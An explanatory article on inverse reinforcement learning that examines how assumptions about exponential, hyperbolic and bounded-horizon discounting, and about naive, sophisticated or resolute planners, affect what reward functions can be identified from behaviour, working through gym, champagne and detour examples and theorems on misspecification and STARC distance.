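# Inferring human preferences from behaviour: assumptions about discounting, myopia and incoherence

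## How preferences are inferred from choices, and where discounting enters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each step of an activity, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, a researcher instead records how someone drives, shops or spends an evening, and an algorithm searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense. Economists have long worked on much the same problem under the name of revealed preference.

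Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers want such reward functions for two purposes. Some want a machine to imitate a skilled person, and for them a false reward function does no harm as long as the machine performs well. Others want to know what the person values, often because a system will make choices on that person's behalf. For this purpose, a false reward function is a serious failure even if it predicts behaviour well. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day but regrets smoking and wishes to quit. A model could predict very accurately how much this person will smoke tomorrow and still be wrong about what they value.

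Every IRL method therefore needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Much of that assumption concerns how much people discount later rewards and whether they foresee their own changes of mind.

### Rewards, policies and the inversion

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. A person without a membership stands outside a gym. She can buy a membership or go home. If she buys one, she can then exercise or go home. If she exercises, she then enjoys the benefits. The example ends there or whenever she goes home.

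The *states* are the situations she can be in (outside without a membership, inside with one, finished with her exercise), and the *actions* are what she can do in each state. The *reward function*, R, gives a number to each step: R(buy) = −1, R(exercise) = −16, R(enjoy) = 30 and R(go home) = 0. These numbers represent how much each step matters to her, in no particular unit. The states, actions and reward function, together with a rule for which state follows which action, form a *Markov decision process*. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and it represents her observed behaviour. Examples are "always buy, always exercise" and "buy, then toss a coin".

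If she counted every step equally, buying and exercising would bring her −1 − 16 + 30 = 13 and going home would bring her nothing, so she ought to buy and exercise. An IRL algorithm has to reverse this calculation and infer rewards from behaviour. To do so, it needs a *behavioural model*, the assumed rule by which a reward function produces a policy. Given the policy, the algorithm searches for a reward function that the rule would turn into that policy. Usually many reward functions fit. For example, doubling all four rewards leaves the best plan unchanged, so nobody could recover their scale from watching her follow it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that infinitely many reward functions may be consistent with the same behaviour.

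Most IRL algorithms rest on one of three behavioural models, which Skalse and Abate set out side by side in their 2023 paper. All three start from the value of an action, meaning its own reward plus the discounted reward of whatever follows. If the person chooses as well as possible from then on, this value, written Q\*, obeys a simple recursion:

Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

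Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward is multiplied by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 to someone already inside the gym, and going home is worth 0.

The simplest model assumes the person is *optimal*, meaning that her policy maximises discounted reward. It predicts that she exercises every time, so a single lapse refutes it. The *Boltzmann-rational* model allows for error by giving each action a probability proportional to exp(λ × Q\*(s, a)), where the inverse temperature λ determines how sharply she responds to differences in value. At λ = 0 she exercises half the time, at λ = 0.1 about three times in four, and at λ = 1 practically always. In this model, mistakes that lose more value are rarer, but mistakes are otherwise random.

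The *maximum causal entropy* model takes her to maximise the expected sum of

γ^t × [ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α × H(π(s_{t+1})) ]

over all steps t, where π is her policy, H is its entropy (a measure of how random her choice is in a given state) and α says how much randomness counts in its own right. In practice it resembles Boltzmann rationality, with one difference in foresight. The Boltzmann-rational person values each action as though she would never err again, while the maximum-entropy person plans with her own later randomness in view.

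The discount factor γ appears in all of these models, which normally assume *exponential discounting*, in which every step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Skalse and Abate find only a handful of exceptions among IRL algorithms, including the work of Evans and colleagues. The convention comes from reinforcement learning more broadly, where a single constant discount factor is still the usual formulation, according to both *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026).

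The convention has a good technical basis. The recursion above uses tomorrow's valuation, multiplied by γ, to calculate today's. Under any other kind of discounting, the person will weigh things differently tomorrow, so the recursion fails. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) lists some other advantages: exponential weights have a finite sum even over an endless future, match a fixed rate of interest, and suit an agent that has the same chance of dying at every step and cares about nothing afterwards. None of these reasons is evidence about how people weigh the future.

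### Four ways to weigh the future

A *discount function* d(t) gives the weight of a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. A stream of rewards r_0, r_1, r_2 and so on is worth the sum of d(t) × r_t. Four such functions recur in the literature.

Exponential discounting gives a reward delayed by t steps the weight d(t) = γ^t. *Hyperbolic discounting* uses d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. This weight falls steeply at first and slowly later. With k = 1, a reward loses half its weight in the first step of delay, but only about 3 per cent of its remaining weight between the thirtieth step and the thirty-first. The usual evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from laboratory studies of people and animals.

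*Quasi-hyperbolic discounting* keeps most of that shape but is easier to calculate with. It sets d(0) = 1 and d(t) = β × γ^t for every later step, with β below 1. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the form in 1968, in a model of how one generation weighs its own consumption against that of its descendants. David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) applied it to conflicts within a single life. The extra weight on the present is called *present bias*, a term O'Donoghue and Rabin coined in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). When β = 1, there is no present bias and discounting is exponential.

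*Bounded-horizon discounting* sets d(t) = 1 up to n steps ahead and 0 after that, so a person gives full weight to every outcome within n steps and ignores later ones. It is the simplest model of *myopia*, the habit of planning or valuing only a short way ahead.

| Steps of delay | Exponential (γ = 0.9) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.6, γ = 0.99) | Bounded horizon (n = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
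| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0 |

The columns differ in how preferences change as time passes, which matters more than their differences in impatience. Someone who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day values 110 dollars tomorrow at 110/2 = 55 dollars now, so she would rather take 100 dollars now. If both sums are delayed by another 30 days, the 100 dollars is worth 100/31 = 3.23 to her and the 110 dollars is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so she prefers to wait for the 110. But if she can still choose on the thirtieth day, she will face the first offer and switch to the 100. This is called a *preference reversal*, because she prefers the larger, later reward when both are far off but the smaller, sooner one when it is near. She values the two sums equally when the 100 is nine days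 away.

A k of 1 per day is unrealistically high, since with it she would refuse 199 dollars tomorrow to get 100 today. But any k above 0.1 produces the same reversal between 100 and 110 dollars.

The quasi-hyperbolic version shows the mechanism most plainly. With the weights in the table, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 0.6 × 0.99 × 110, or about 65, against 100 today. When both sums lie in the future, β multiplies both of them and drops out of the comparison, which leaves 0.99 × 110 = 108.9 against 100. Costs work the same way. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine asking people in February whether they would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. They expect nearly everyone to choose the seven hours, and most to put the work off when 1 April arrives. (They offer this as an appeal to common experience. It is not a measurement.)

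A bounded horizon also produces reversals, though they can run the other way, toward more patience as the date approaches. Someone who looks exactly 30 days ahead sees the 100 dollars on day 30 but not the 110 on day 31, so she chooses the 100. A day later she sees both and prefers the 110. Lattimore and Hutter show that this kind of reversal can leave an agent with nothing. Their agent looks only at the present step and the next one. It can claim a single reward at any time, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 2/3 at the second step to 3/4 at the third, without ever reaching 1. At every step, waiting once more looks better than claiming, so the agent always intends to claim at the next step and never collects anything. An exponential discounter in the same position stops waiting after finitely many steps, because the reward's growth slows down and the discounting does not.

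The economist Robert Strotz had identified the general problem half a century earlier. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), he asked when people who keep reconsidering their plans will stick to the original one if nothing unexpected happens. He concluded that they will do so only if they discount at a constant rate. Up to scaling, exponential discounting is the only time-consistent form.

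The ratio d(t+1)/d(t) is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps when it is delayed by one more step. In the hyperbolic example, this ratio is 0.5 close up and about 0.97 a month away. Whenever the ratio differs between two distances, some pair of rewards, one step apart, has amounts whose ratio falls between the two values (100/110, for example, is about 0.91), and the person will reverse their ranking of that pair from one distance to the other. Preventing such reversals requires the ratio to be the same number γ at every distance, so d(t) = γ^t.

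Strotz's result holds only if the weight depends on the delay alone. He distinguished delay from calendar date. He might value champagne on 26 September because that day is near, or because it is his birthday, and in the second case the weight does not change as the day approaches. Under Lattimore and Hutter's more general rule, a person stays consistent if the weights she applies at any later time are the original weights multiplied by some constant. Someone who cares equally about every day until a fixed retirement date, and not at all about the days after it, meets this condition even though she is not an exponential discounter, but someone who always looks exactly ten years ahead does not meet it.

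### What a person does about her own inconsistency

An exponential discounter's best plan stays the same over time, but for anyone else the best plan depends on when they evaluate it, so a discount function alone does not determine what they will do. The modeller must also specify how the person deals with their own changes of mind. Strotz described people who never notice these changes and keep abandoning their plans, people who bind themselves in advance, and people who reject any plan they would not carry out. Skalse and Abate define a similar set of types, and the gym example shows how they differ.

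Suppose the person outside the gym discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so that d(t) = 1/(1 + t). Before she buys a membership, buying contributes −1 immediately, exercising contributes −16/2 = −8 one step later, and the benefits contribute 30/3 = 10 two steps later. The full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going straight home (0) or buying a membership and then going home (−1). Once she has bought it, exercising and its benefits are each one step closer. Exercising now contributes −16 and the benefits contribute 30/2 = 15, for a total of −1, so going home is better because it is still worth 0. The ranking has changed only because the delays have changed, since her information and rewards are the same as before.

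A *resolute* person keeps to her first plan. She still measures every delay from the moment she stood on the pavement, so she buys and exercises. In longer problems her behaviour can look odd, because what she does in a given state may depend on when she reached it.

A *naive* person wrongly expects to keep to her plan. In each state she works out the best plan from there, measuring delays from that moment, and takes its first step. She buys, intending to exercise, and then goes home, which is the worst of the three paths by the preferences she had on the pavement.

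A *sophisticated* person foresees her later choices and plans around them. Working backwards, she sees that she would go home once inside, so buying the membership would only lose her its price. She therefore goes home at once. She ends up with 0, which is better than the naive person's −1, but she misses out on the plan she would have liked best, which is worth 1.

She would pay a surcharge of up to 1 for a gym membership that somehow compelled her to exercise. Economists call a restriction that people place on their own later choices a *commitment device*. Strotz gave himself as an example. He had his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest he gave up. Naive people see no need for a commitment device because they expect their future selves to follow their plans.

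A sophisticated person can still lack self-control, and O'Donoghue and Rabin show that foresight can make matters worse when a temptation is immediately pleasant but waiting would be better. She knows that she will give in near the end, so she sees no point in holding out just before then. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so she gives in early. A naive person may wait longer because she wrongly believes that she will hold out. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that real people are a mixture, aware of the problem but inclined to underestimate it.

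Evans and colleagues built the same distinction into a program, in which the naive and sophisticated models differ only in how a simulated person predicts her own next choice when valuing an action. The naive person predicts that she will choose with today's weights, as though the choice were still one step away, while the sophisticated person predicts the choice she will really make, with the delay back at zero. Skalse and Abate likewise take the Boltzmann-rational rule and replace Q\* with a resolute, naive or sophisticated value, which gives three noisy behavioural models for any discount function. They consider only tasks that are certain to end, because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future. They also prove that under exponential discounting, resolute, naive and sophisticated behaviour all coincide with optimal behaviour. A researcher who assumes exponential discounting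 therefore never has to choose between the three, and may not notice that other discount functions require that choice.

### Running the example backwards

Skalse and Abate use the gym example to show what different people would do. It takes only a little more arithmetic to reverse the example, so that an observer has to infer what kind of person someone is from what she did.

An observer sees a naive hyperbolic discounter buy a gym membership and then go home without exercising. He assumes that she discounts exponentially. Suppose at first that he knows her true rewards but not her discount factor γ. Buying and then going home is worth −1 for any γ, because the cost comes immediately and going home brings no reward, whereas going straight home is worth 0. An exponential discounter would therefore buy only if she planned to exercise. That plan is worth −1 − 16γ + 30γ², which is positive only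 if γ is above about 0.59. But she would go home after buying only if exercise were then not worth the effort, meaning that −16 + 30γ is at most 0. This requires a γ of about 0.53 or less, so no single γ can explain both choices.

An analyst who models the woman as Boltzmann-rational can use noise to explain her behaviour. Her behaviour is most probable when γ is zero and λ is about 0.2. These values describe someone who gives the future no weight and buys a membership by mistake nearly half the times she passes a gym. Even this best fit assigns a probability of only about 43 per cent to what she did. If she did the same thing every January, the model would still predict only about half of her purchases.

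In ordinary IRL the observer has to infer the rewards, which makes her choices easier to explain but leads him to a worse conclusion. He can suppose that she likes buying memberships, so that R(buy) is positive, and that exercise is not worth it to her. This explanation fits her choices at every value of γ. A system acting on this reward function would send her offers from other gyms and have no reason to help her get to the one she has joined, even though she bought the membership in order to exercise.

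Had she been sophisticated, the observer would have seen her walk past the gym and noticed nothing wrong. Any γ below about 0.59 explains that choice, as does a simple dislike of exercise, and the record contains no evidence that she would have paid extra to be made to go. The exponential model does not fit the naive person's behaviour as long as the rewards stay fixed, but it fits the sophisticated person's behaviour at the first attempt while misrepresenting her preferences.

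Most of the work on IRL and human bias is about mistakes of this kind. *Misattribution* means reading a bias as a preference, or a preference as a bias, because the behavioural model is wrong. A behavioural model is *misspecified* if it differs from the process that produced the behaviour. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever build a perfectly specified model of human behaviour, except perhaps in narrow domains. The practical question is therefore how much damage a given error does.

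Evans and colleagues describe a case in which the wrong model reverses a person's inferred preferences. A simulated walker passes through a small town three times, eating twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café, which the walker reaches by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. Under a model without time inconsistency, one would infer from the number of meals that the walker prefers doughnuts and treat the café visit as noise. The researchers' own model, which allows for naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, because the detour is consistent with avoiding temptation and the doughnut meals with giving in to it. This is only weak support, and it depends on the prior. The less noise they expected beforehand, the further the probability rose above 0.59.

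An observer can also err in the other direction, by assuming that everybody is a naive hyperbolic discounter. Suppose he watches a second woman buy a gym membership and go home. He concludes that she wants to exercise but lacks the will, and his system starts sending her reminders. But she may simply like being a member, or she may have bought the membership to keep her options open in an uncertain month. Strotz noted that people will pay for a wider range of later choices, and he thought this was the main reason they do not bind themselves more often. The reward function that was wrong for the first woman may therefore fit the second, and nobody could distinguish the two women by these two actions alone.

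Strotz's champagne example illustrates the same point about time. A man whose birthday is 26 September is offered, on 26 August, one bottle that night or two in a month, and he waits for the two. On 26 September he gets the same offer and takes the one bottle that night. An observer who models only delays sees opposite choices on identical terms and attributes the second to temptation. But if asked in August, the man would have said that on his birthday he would want the one bottle that evening, so a system that locked up the champagne to protect him from temptation would be overruling a preference he had held all along.

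## What can be proved about rewards learned under a right or wrong discount assumption

The observers in the gym and champagne examples saw only a few actions. Suppose an observer could watch someone face the same choices until he knew the exact probability of every action in every state. He still could not determine her reward function, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Researchers call a reward function *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data leave more than one candidate. Whether this ambiguity does any harm depends on how the person discounts and on what the observer assumes about her discounting.

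### Payments that cancel out

Suppose someone can go straight to her destination or detour through one extra state. Entering that state gives her a reward of −95, and leaving it one step later gives her a reward of 100. If her discount factor is 0.95, the detour is worth −95 + 0.95 × 100 = 0 to her. She would behave the same way if both rewards were zero, so nobody could learn about them by watching her.

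To a person with a discount factor of 0.90, the same detour is worth −95 + 90 = −5. The payments can be any size, so this discrepancy can be made as large as we like. Multiplying both payments by 1,000 leaves the detour worth exactly 0 at 0.95 but makes it worth −5,000 at 0.90. If the signs are also reversed, so that entering pays and leaving costs, the detour is worth +5,000 at 0.90.

These payments are an instance of *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Potential shaping assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. In the discounted total for a path, the Φ of each state between the first and last is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so it cancels. If Φ is zero at the end of the task, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every plan and so does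 not change how the plans rank. In the detour example, Φ is −100 for the extra state and zero elsewhere.

The cancelling payments can also go unnoticed when there is a real preference. Suppose the woman with a discount factor of 0.95 likes the detour and gets a reward of 20 on arrival. If the payments of 95 and 100 are added to her reward function, the detour is still worth 20 at her own discount factor. At 0.90 it is worth 15, so a planner using 0.90 would still send her that way. But if the added payments were more than four times as large, the planner would keep her away from a place she likes.

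### When the observer's model is right

The easiest case is a Boltzmann-rational person who discounts exponentially, watched by an observer who knows both γ and λ. The observer can learn from her mistakes, because the ratio between the probabilities of two actions is exp(λ × the difference in their values). He can therefore calculate the difference from the probabilities. In the gym example with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, a member exercises about three times in four. The odds are 3 to 1, so exercising is worth ln 3 / 0.1, or about 11, more to her than going home. The observer cannot recover the values themselves, because the odds would be the same if both actions were worth 1,000 more.

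Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that this freedom consists of two kinds of change to the reward function, potential shaping and redistribution of reward over next states. As an example of redistribution, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 5 and 5. The same result holds for the maximum causal entropy model.

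Neither change affects how policies are ranked as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, combine this result with an earlier one of theirs. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. So an observer with the right model learns a reward function that ranks every policy correctly, though he may still misunderstand the person's motives. With γ = 0.9, he could conclude that the gym member values exercise itself at 11 and its benefits at 0, when she actually values them at −16 and 30. He would still be right that she should go to the gym.

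An observer who models people as perfectly optimal can infer less about their rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that, besides the unknown scale, a constant reward function makes every behaviour optimal, and one policy may be optimal under two quite different reward functions. Someone who never errs reveals only her favourite action in each state, not how much worse the others are. Skalse and Abate prove that, because of this, the optimal model cannot guarantee the right ranking of policies in any but the most trivial environment, even when it is correct.

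### The right model of a hyperbolic discounter

Skalse and Abate (2025) extended this analysis to other discount functions, asking which reward functions produce the same policy under noisy (Boltzmann) versions of the naive and sophisticated models. Boltzmann-naive behaviour determines R up to what they call *naive potential shaping*, and Boltzmann-sophisticated behaviour determines it up to *sophisticated potential shaping* (their Theorems 6 and 7). As before, two reward functions are indistinguishable if, in each state, switching from one to the other changes the values of all the actions by the same amount, but these are now the values that a naive or a sophisticated person would calculate.

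Under exponential discounting, a short formula gives the reward changes that cancel out. Non-exponential discounting has no such formula, because two changes that cancel when viewed from one step away may not cancel from two. Skalse and Abate instead construct the changes by working backwards from the end of the task, adjusting the rewards at each earlier step to offset the effects of later changes.

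The gym example illustrates this. The naive woman discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, and her rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits. From inside the gym, the benefits are worth 15, so if they are removed, the reward for exercising must rise from −16 to −1 to keep the value of exercising at −1. From the pavement, the plan to exercise was worth −8 + 10 = 2. It is now worth −0.5, so she would plan to go straight home after buying, which is worth 0. The reward for buying must therefore rise from −1 to 1 to keep the value of buying at 1.

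The result is a second woman, who rather likes buying memberships, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. She behaves exactly like the first woman at every λ. With λ = 1, for example, both buy a membership about 73 per cent of the time, and once inside, both exercise about 27 per cent of the time. Even an observer who knew that both were naive hyperbolic discounters, and knew k and λ, could not tell them apart, however long they watched. But a patient person with γ = 0.95 should buy a membership and exercise if she has the first woman's rewards, and buy one but not exercise if she has the second's.

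The exponential model failed earlier in this example because it was the wrong model, but even with a fully correct model, the observer still cannot tell whether to help her exercise.

An observer cannot identify a woman's rewards from her choices even if she is sophisticated. With the original rewards, a membership is worth −1 to a sophisticated woman because she knows that she would not use it. A woman whose rewards are −1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits would produce the same choice probabilities, although she has no reason to join a gym or exercise.

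The ambiguity is harmless for exponential discounters because an observer who wants to help one can plan with that person's own discount factor, under which the hidden reward terms cancel. To help someone overcome present bias, the observer has to plan with different weights from those that shaped the person's behaviour. The hidden terms no longer cancel under the new weights, so the ambiguity becomes harmful.

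One plausible candidate for those different weights is no discounting at all. Skalse and Abate show that a hyperbolic discounter who looks at a task from far enough ahead ranks two policies as a non-discounter would, provided the non-discounter is not indifferent between them. An exponential discounter with γ close enough to 1 ranks them the same way. So a helper might reasonably try to compute the undiscounted plan, because the person being helped would choose it herself from far enough ahead. However, her behaviour does not determine what that plan is.

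#### How general the problem is

Skalse and Abate prove two general versions of this result. In both, an observer learns rewards from a person with discount function d₁ and then uses them to work out what someone with a different discount function, d₂, would do. Both versions apply to any combination of resolute, naive and sophisticated people, and assume *episodic* environments, which are certain to end within a fixed number of steps.

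The broader of the two (Theorem 9) applies to almost every such environment, requiring only that some state before the end is *controllable*, meaning that the person's choice of action affects the probability of reaching it. If d₁ and d₂ give different weights to a reward one step away (d₁(1) ≠ d₂(1)), then for every reward function R₁ there is another, R₂, that produces the same behaviour as R₁ under d₁ but different behaviour under d₂. If d₂ is exponential, R₂ can also be chosen so that its optimal policy differs from R₁'s.

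The proof uses the detour again. Skalse and Abate pick a controllable state that comes before all the others, add x to the reward for entering it and subtract x/d₁(1) from the reward for leaving. For the person with d₁, the two changes cancel, and the earlier rewards need no adjustment because no earlier choice affects whether she gets there. For the person with d₂, entering is now worth x × (1 − d₂(1)/d₁(1)) more. Since x can be any number, this change can outweigh everything else she cares about at that point.

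Because of its condition on one-step weights, the theorem does not cover the case where a hyperbolic discounter has parameter k and an exponential discounter has γ = 1/(1 + k), since both give the next step a weight of 1/(1 + k). For k = 1, that weight is one half. The weights diverge quickly after that step, because the exponential weight keeps halving while the hyperbolic weight falls more slowly.

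Theorem 8 shows that if the two discount functions differ at any delay that could occur in the task, the learned rewards are too ambiguous in at least one environment, though not necessarily the one at hand. The example of the two women at the gym shows how a difference at the second step can matter. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 would buy a membership if it had the second woman's rewards, but not if it had the first woman's.

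Skalse and Abate have no exact description of the ambiguity for resolute people, because a resolute person's choice may depend on when she reaches it. In one of their examples, she can take 2 now or 3 one step later. If she starts at this choice, the 3 is worth only 1.5 to a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, so she takes the 2. If she reaches it after two steps and still counts delays from the beginning, she compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits. The two cases would need different adjustments to the reward, and a reward function that depends only on the step itself may not be able to supply both.

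The sophisticated model needs an extra assumption about how ties are broken. Suppose a sophisticated person will later choose between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 one step after that, and will value them equally when she chooses. One step before the choice, she values them at 1/2 and 2/3, so she cares which one her later self picks. Skalse and Abate assume that her later self picks at random with equal probabilities. This convention is minor, but an observer inferring her preferences also has to get it right.

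### When the discount factor is wrong

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the person discounts. In practice, the observer will have an imperfect estimate. Skalse and Abate (2024) think in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that misspecification may be "practically insurmountable" if a slight error in the behavioural model can cause a large error in the inferred rewards.

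To find out whether it can, we need a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Joey Hong and colleagues' 2022 error bounds treat each reward function as a list of numbers and use the straight-line distance between the lists. Skalse and Abate object that this distance has little to do with how the reward functions rank policies. Multiplying every reward by a million produces an enormous distance without changing which policies are better. Reversing all the signs of a reward function with tiny numbers produces a tiny distance, even though the best policy becomes the worst.

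They use *STARC distance* instead (the name is short for standardised reward comparison). The calculation has three steps:

1. Among all the reward functions that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squares. This strips out payments that cancel.
2. Scale the result so that its sum of squares is 1, unless it is zero throughout. This removes differences of scale.
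3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It is 0.5 if one ranks all policies equally and the other does not. No other values are possible in the detour example, where the only choice is whether to make the detour. The calculation requires a discount factor, which determines which payments cancel in step 1.

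Theorem 4 of the sensitivity paper covers an observer who assumes a discount factor γ₁ when the person's is γ₂. If the two differ at all, the observer has no guarantee of learning a reward function within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. This holds for every behavioural model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, including the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models. It also holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next, whichever discount factor γ₃ is used to compare the reward functions.

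The proof is short, and the detour is enough to follow it. Since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, γ₃ must differ from at least one of them.

Suppose first that rewards are compared using the person's discount factor, 0.95, while the observer assumes 0.90. A reward of −90 for entering a state and +100 for leaving it one step later cancel at 0.90, so the observer can't detect them under his model. At 0.95 they are worth +5, or −5 if their signs are reversed. His algorithm could include either version, at any scale, in the rewards it returns and fit the data equally well.

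Now suppose the comparison uses 0.90. The person's own behaviour then does not reveal the payments. One woman with a discount factor of 0.95 loses 95 on entering and gains 100 on leaving, and another with the same discount factor gains 95 and loses 100. They behave identically, so the observer learns the same reward function for both. But at 0.90 their actual reward functions are opposites, a distance of 1 apart, so the learned one must be at least 0.5 from one of them. This is the source of the 0.5 in the theorem.

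A very small error in the discount factor is no better than a large one, because the payments can be any size. If the observer assumes 0.949 instead of 0.95, he values payments of −95 and +100 at −0.1 instead of 0. He values payments 50,000 times as large at −5,000, the same as before.

#### Errors that do no harm, and others that do

A wrong inverse temperature λ is harmless by comparison. Skalse and Abate showed in their 2023 paper that an observer can assume any λ for a Boltzmann-rational person and still learn the right ranking of policies. The Boltzmann formula always multiplies λ by the value of an action, so halving λ has the same effect as halving every reward. If a gym member exercises three times in four, an observer who assumes λ = 0.1 concludes that exercising is worth 11 to her, and one who assumes λ = 0.2 concludes that it is worth 5.5. Both would give her the same advice, though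 the difference would matter if they wanted to weigh her interests against someone else's. The weight α on randomness in the maximum causal entropy model is harmless for the same reason.

Only one of the two parameters can safely be set to a default value, although both look like technical settings.

Skalse and Abate also give a general, exact condition for an error in the assumed model to be tolerable. For the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, the person must behave precisely as the model would predict for a reward function slightly different from her true one. Such an error only shifts the inferred rewards a little. It is hard to see why a real person's departures from Boltzmann rationality would take that form. The condition does not require her behaviour to resemble what the model predicts for her true rewards.

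Skalse and Abate consider an observer whose record of a person's policy is slightly wrong, as any record based on a finite number of observations will be. Even this small error can lead the observer to infer the opposite preferences, because people with very weak preferences behave almost at random whichever way those preferences point. Assuming a minimum size for rewards does not exclude such cases, because large rewards that cancel out can be added to a weak preference. This makes the reward function as large as one likes and leaves the behaviour almost random.

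A mistaken view of the environment causes the same problem as a wrong discount factor. In one of the paper's examples, a person moves around a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right may become a diagonal one. Two reward functions can agree in expectation on the slippery floor, both favouring steps to the right, but disagree completely on a dry floor, where one favours right and the other left. As with the discount factor, an observer who misjudges how slippery the floor is has no guarantee below 0.5. The problem differs slightly for human data, because people act on their beliefs about the world, and an observer may know the world better than he knows those beliefs.

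#### A wrong hyperbolic parameter

Theorem 4 is about exponential discount factors. Skalse and Abate asked at the end of the 2024 paper whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting, and in 2025 they still listed a misspecified discount function as a problem for further work.

The 2025 results still nearly answer the question. Two hyperbolic discounters with different values of k give different weights to the next step, so by Theorem 9, rewards learned from one are too ambiguous to determine what the other would do. The numbers from the earlier example apply here too. Someone with k = 1/19 gives the next step a weight of 0.95, and someone with k = 1/9 gives it 0.90. At the start of the detour, losing 95 immediately and gaining 100 one step later is worth 0 to the first person and −5 to the second.

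Theorem 9 does not measure the error that results when an observer assumes the wrong k for a person. But the proof of Theorem 4 needs only a pattern of rewards that cancels out under one discount function and not under another, and the proof of Theorem 9 supplies such patterns for hyperbolic discounters in episodic environments. A wrong k is therefore probably as damaging, in the worst case, as a wrong γ. This is an inference from the two proofs that neither paper draws.

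### How much weight the worst case deserves

These theorems are about guarantees, and a single bad pair of reward functions defeats a guarantee even if the observer would do well with nearly all others. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this. In the detour example, the trouble came from payments of tens of thousands whose ratio happened to be exactly 0.95 to 1. Few people have preferences like that, and an algorithm that favours simple explanations would not propose them.

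Excluding them can make the observer's error in the inferred reward roughly proportional to his mistake about γ. Suppose he knows that the woman gets no reward for entering the extra state, only for leaving it. Her true reward for leaving is 100 and her discount factor is 0.95, so her choices show that the detour is worth 95 to her. If he assumes a discount factor of 0.90, he infers a reward of 95/0.90, or about 106. If he assumes 0.949, he infers about 100.1.

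Skalse and Abate suggest this remedy themselves. An observer may know that a reward function depends only on certain features, or that it is likely to be simple, and if none of the remaining candidates form a bad pair, the negative results no longer apply. But the true reward function has to be among the candidates. Suppose entering the state costs the woman 50, so that the detour is worth only 45 to her. An observer who has ruled out entry costs and correctly assumes a discount factor of 0.95 will conclude that leaving is worth about 47, roughly half its true value. He will predict her detours perfectly but can mispredict what she would do if she were already inside.

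The results show that behaviour alone cannot prevent a small error in γ from ruining the inferred rewards, and that any protection comes from what the observer assumes about the rewards. They do not show that such an error usually ruins them. In the gym example, it is not obvious which assumption the observer should make. The woman who likes buying memberships has smaller rewards than the woman who wants to be fit, and by some measures simpler ones, so an observer who prefers simpler rewards might well conclude that a woman who wants to be fit likes buying memberships.

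A second objection is that STARC distance compares how two reward functions rank all policies, including many that nobody would consider. For example, one person might value three restaurants at 2, 1 and 0, and another might value the same restaurants at 2, 0 and 1. The STARC distance between their rewards is exactly 0.5, even though advice based on either person's rewards would suit the other perfectly as long as their shared favourite is open.

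Skalse and Abate overstate somewhat when they describe a STARC distance of 0.5 as very large and say it corresponds to reward functions that are nearly orthogonal, or unrelated. By their own definition, orthogonal reward functions are about 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. They accept that STARC distance is a demanding standard and that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

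The STARC distance is a strict measure, but there is a good reason to use it. Suppose someone switches policies because a learned reward function favours the change. Her loss under her true rewards, as a share of the gap between her best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards, and for some switch it is at least another constant times that distance. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The strictness of the measure also cannot explain the detour example, because that example involves only one choice and the learned reward function gets it wrong.

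### Watching people in more than one environment

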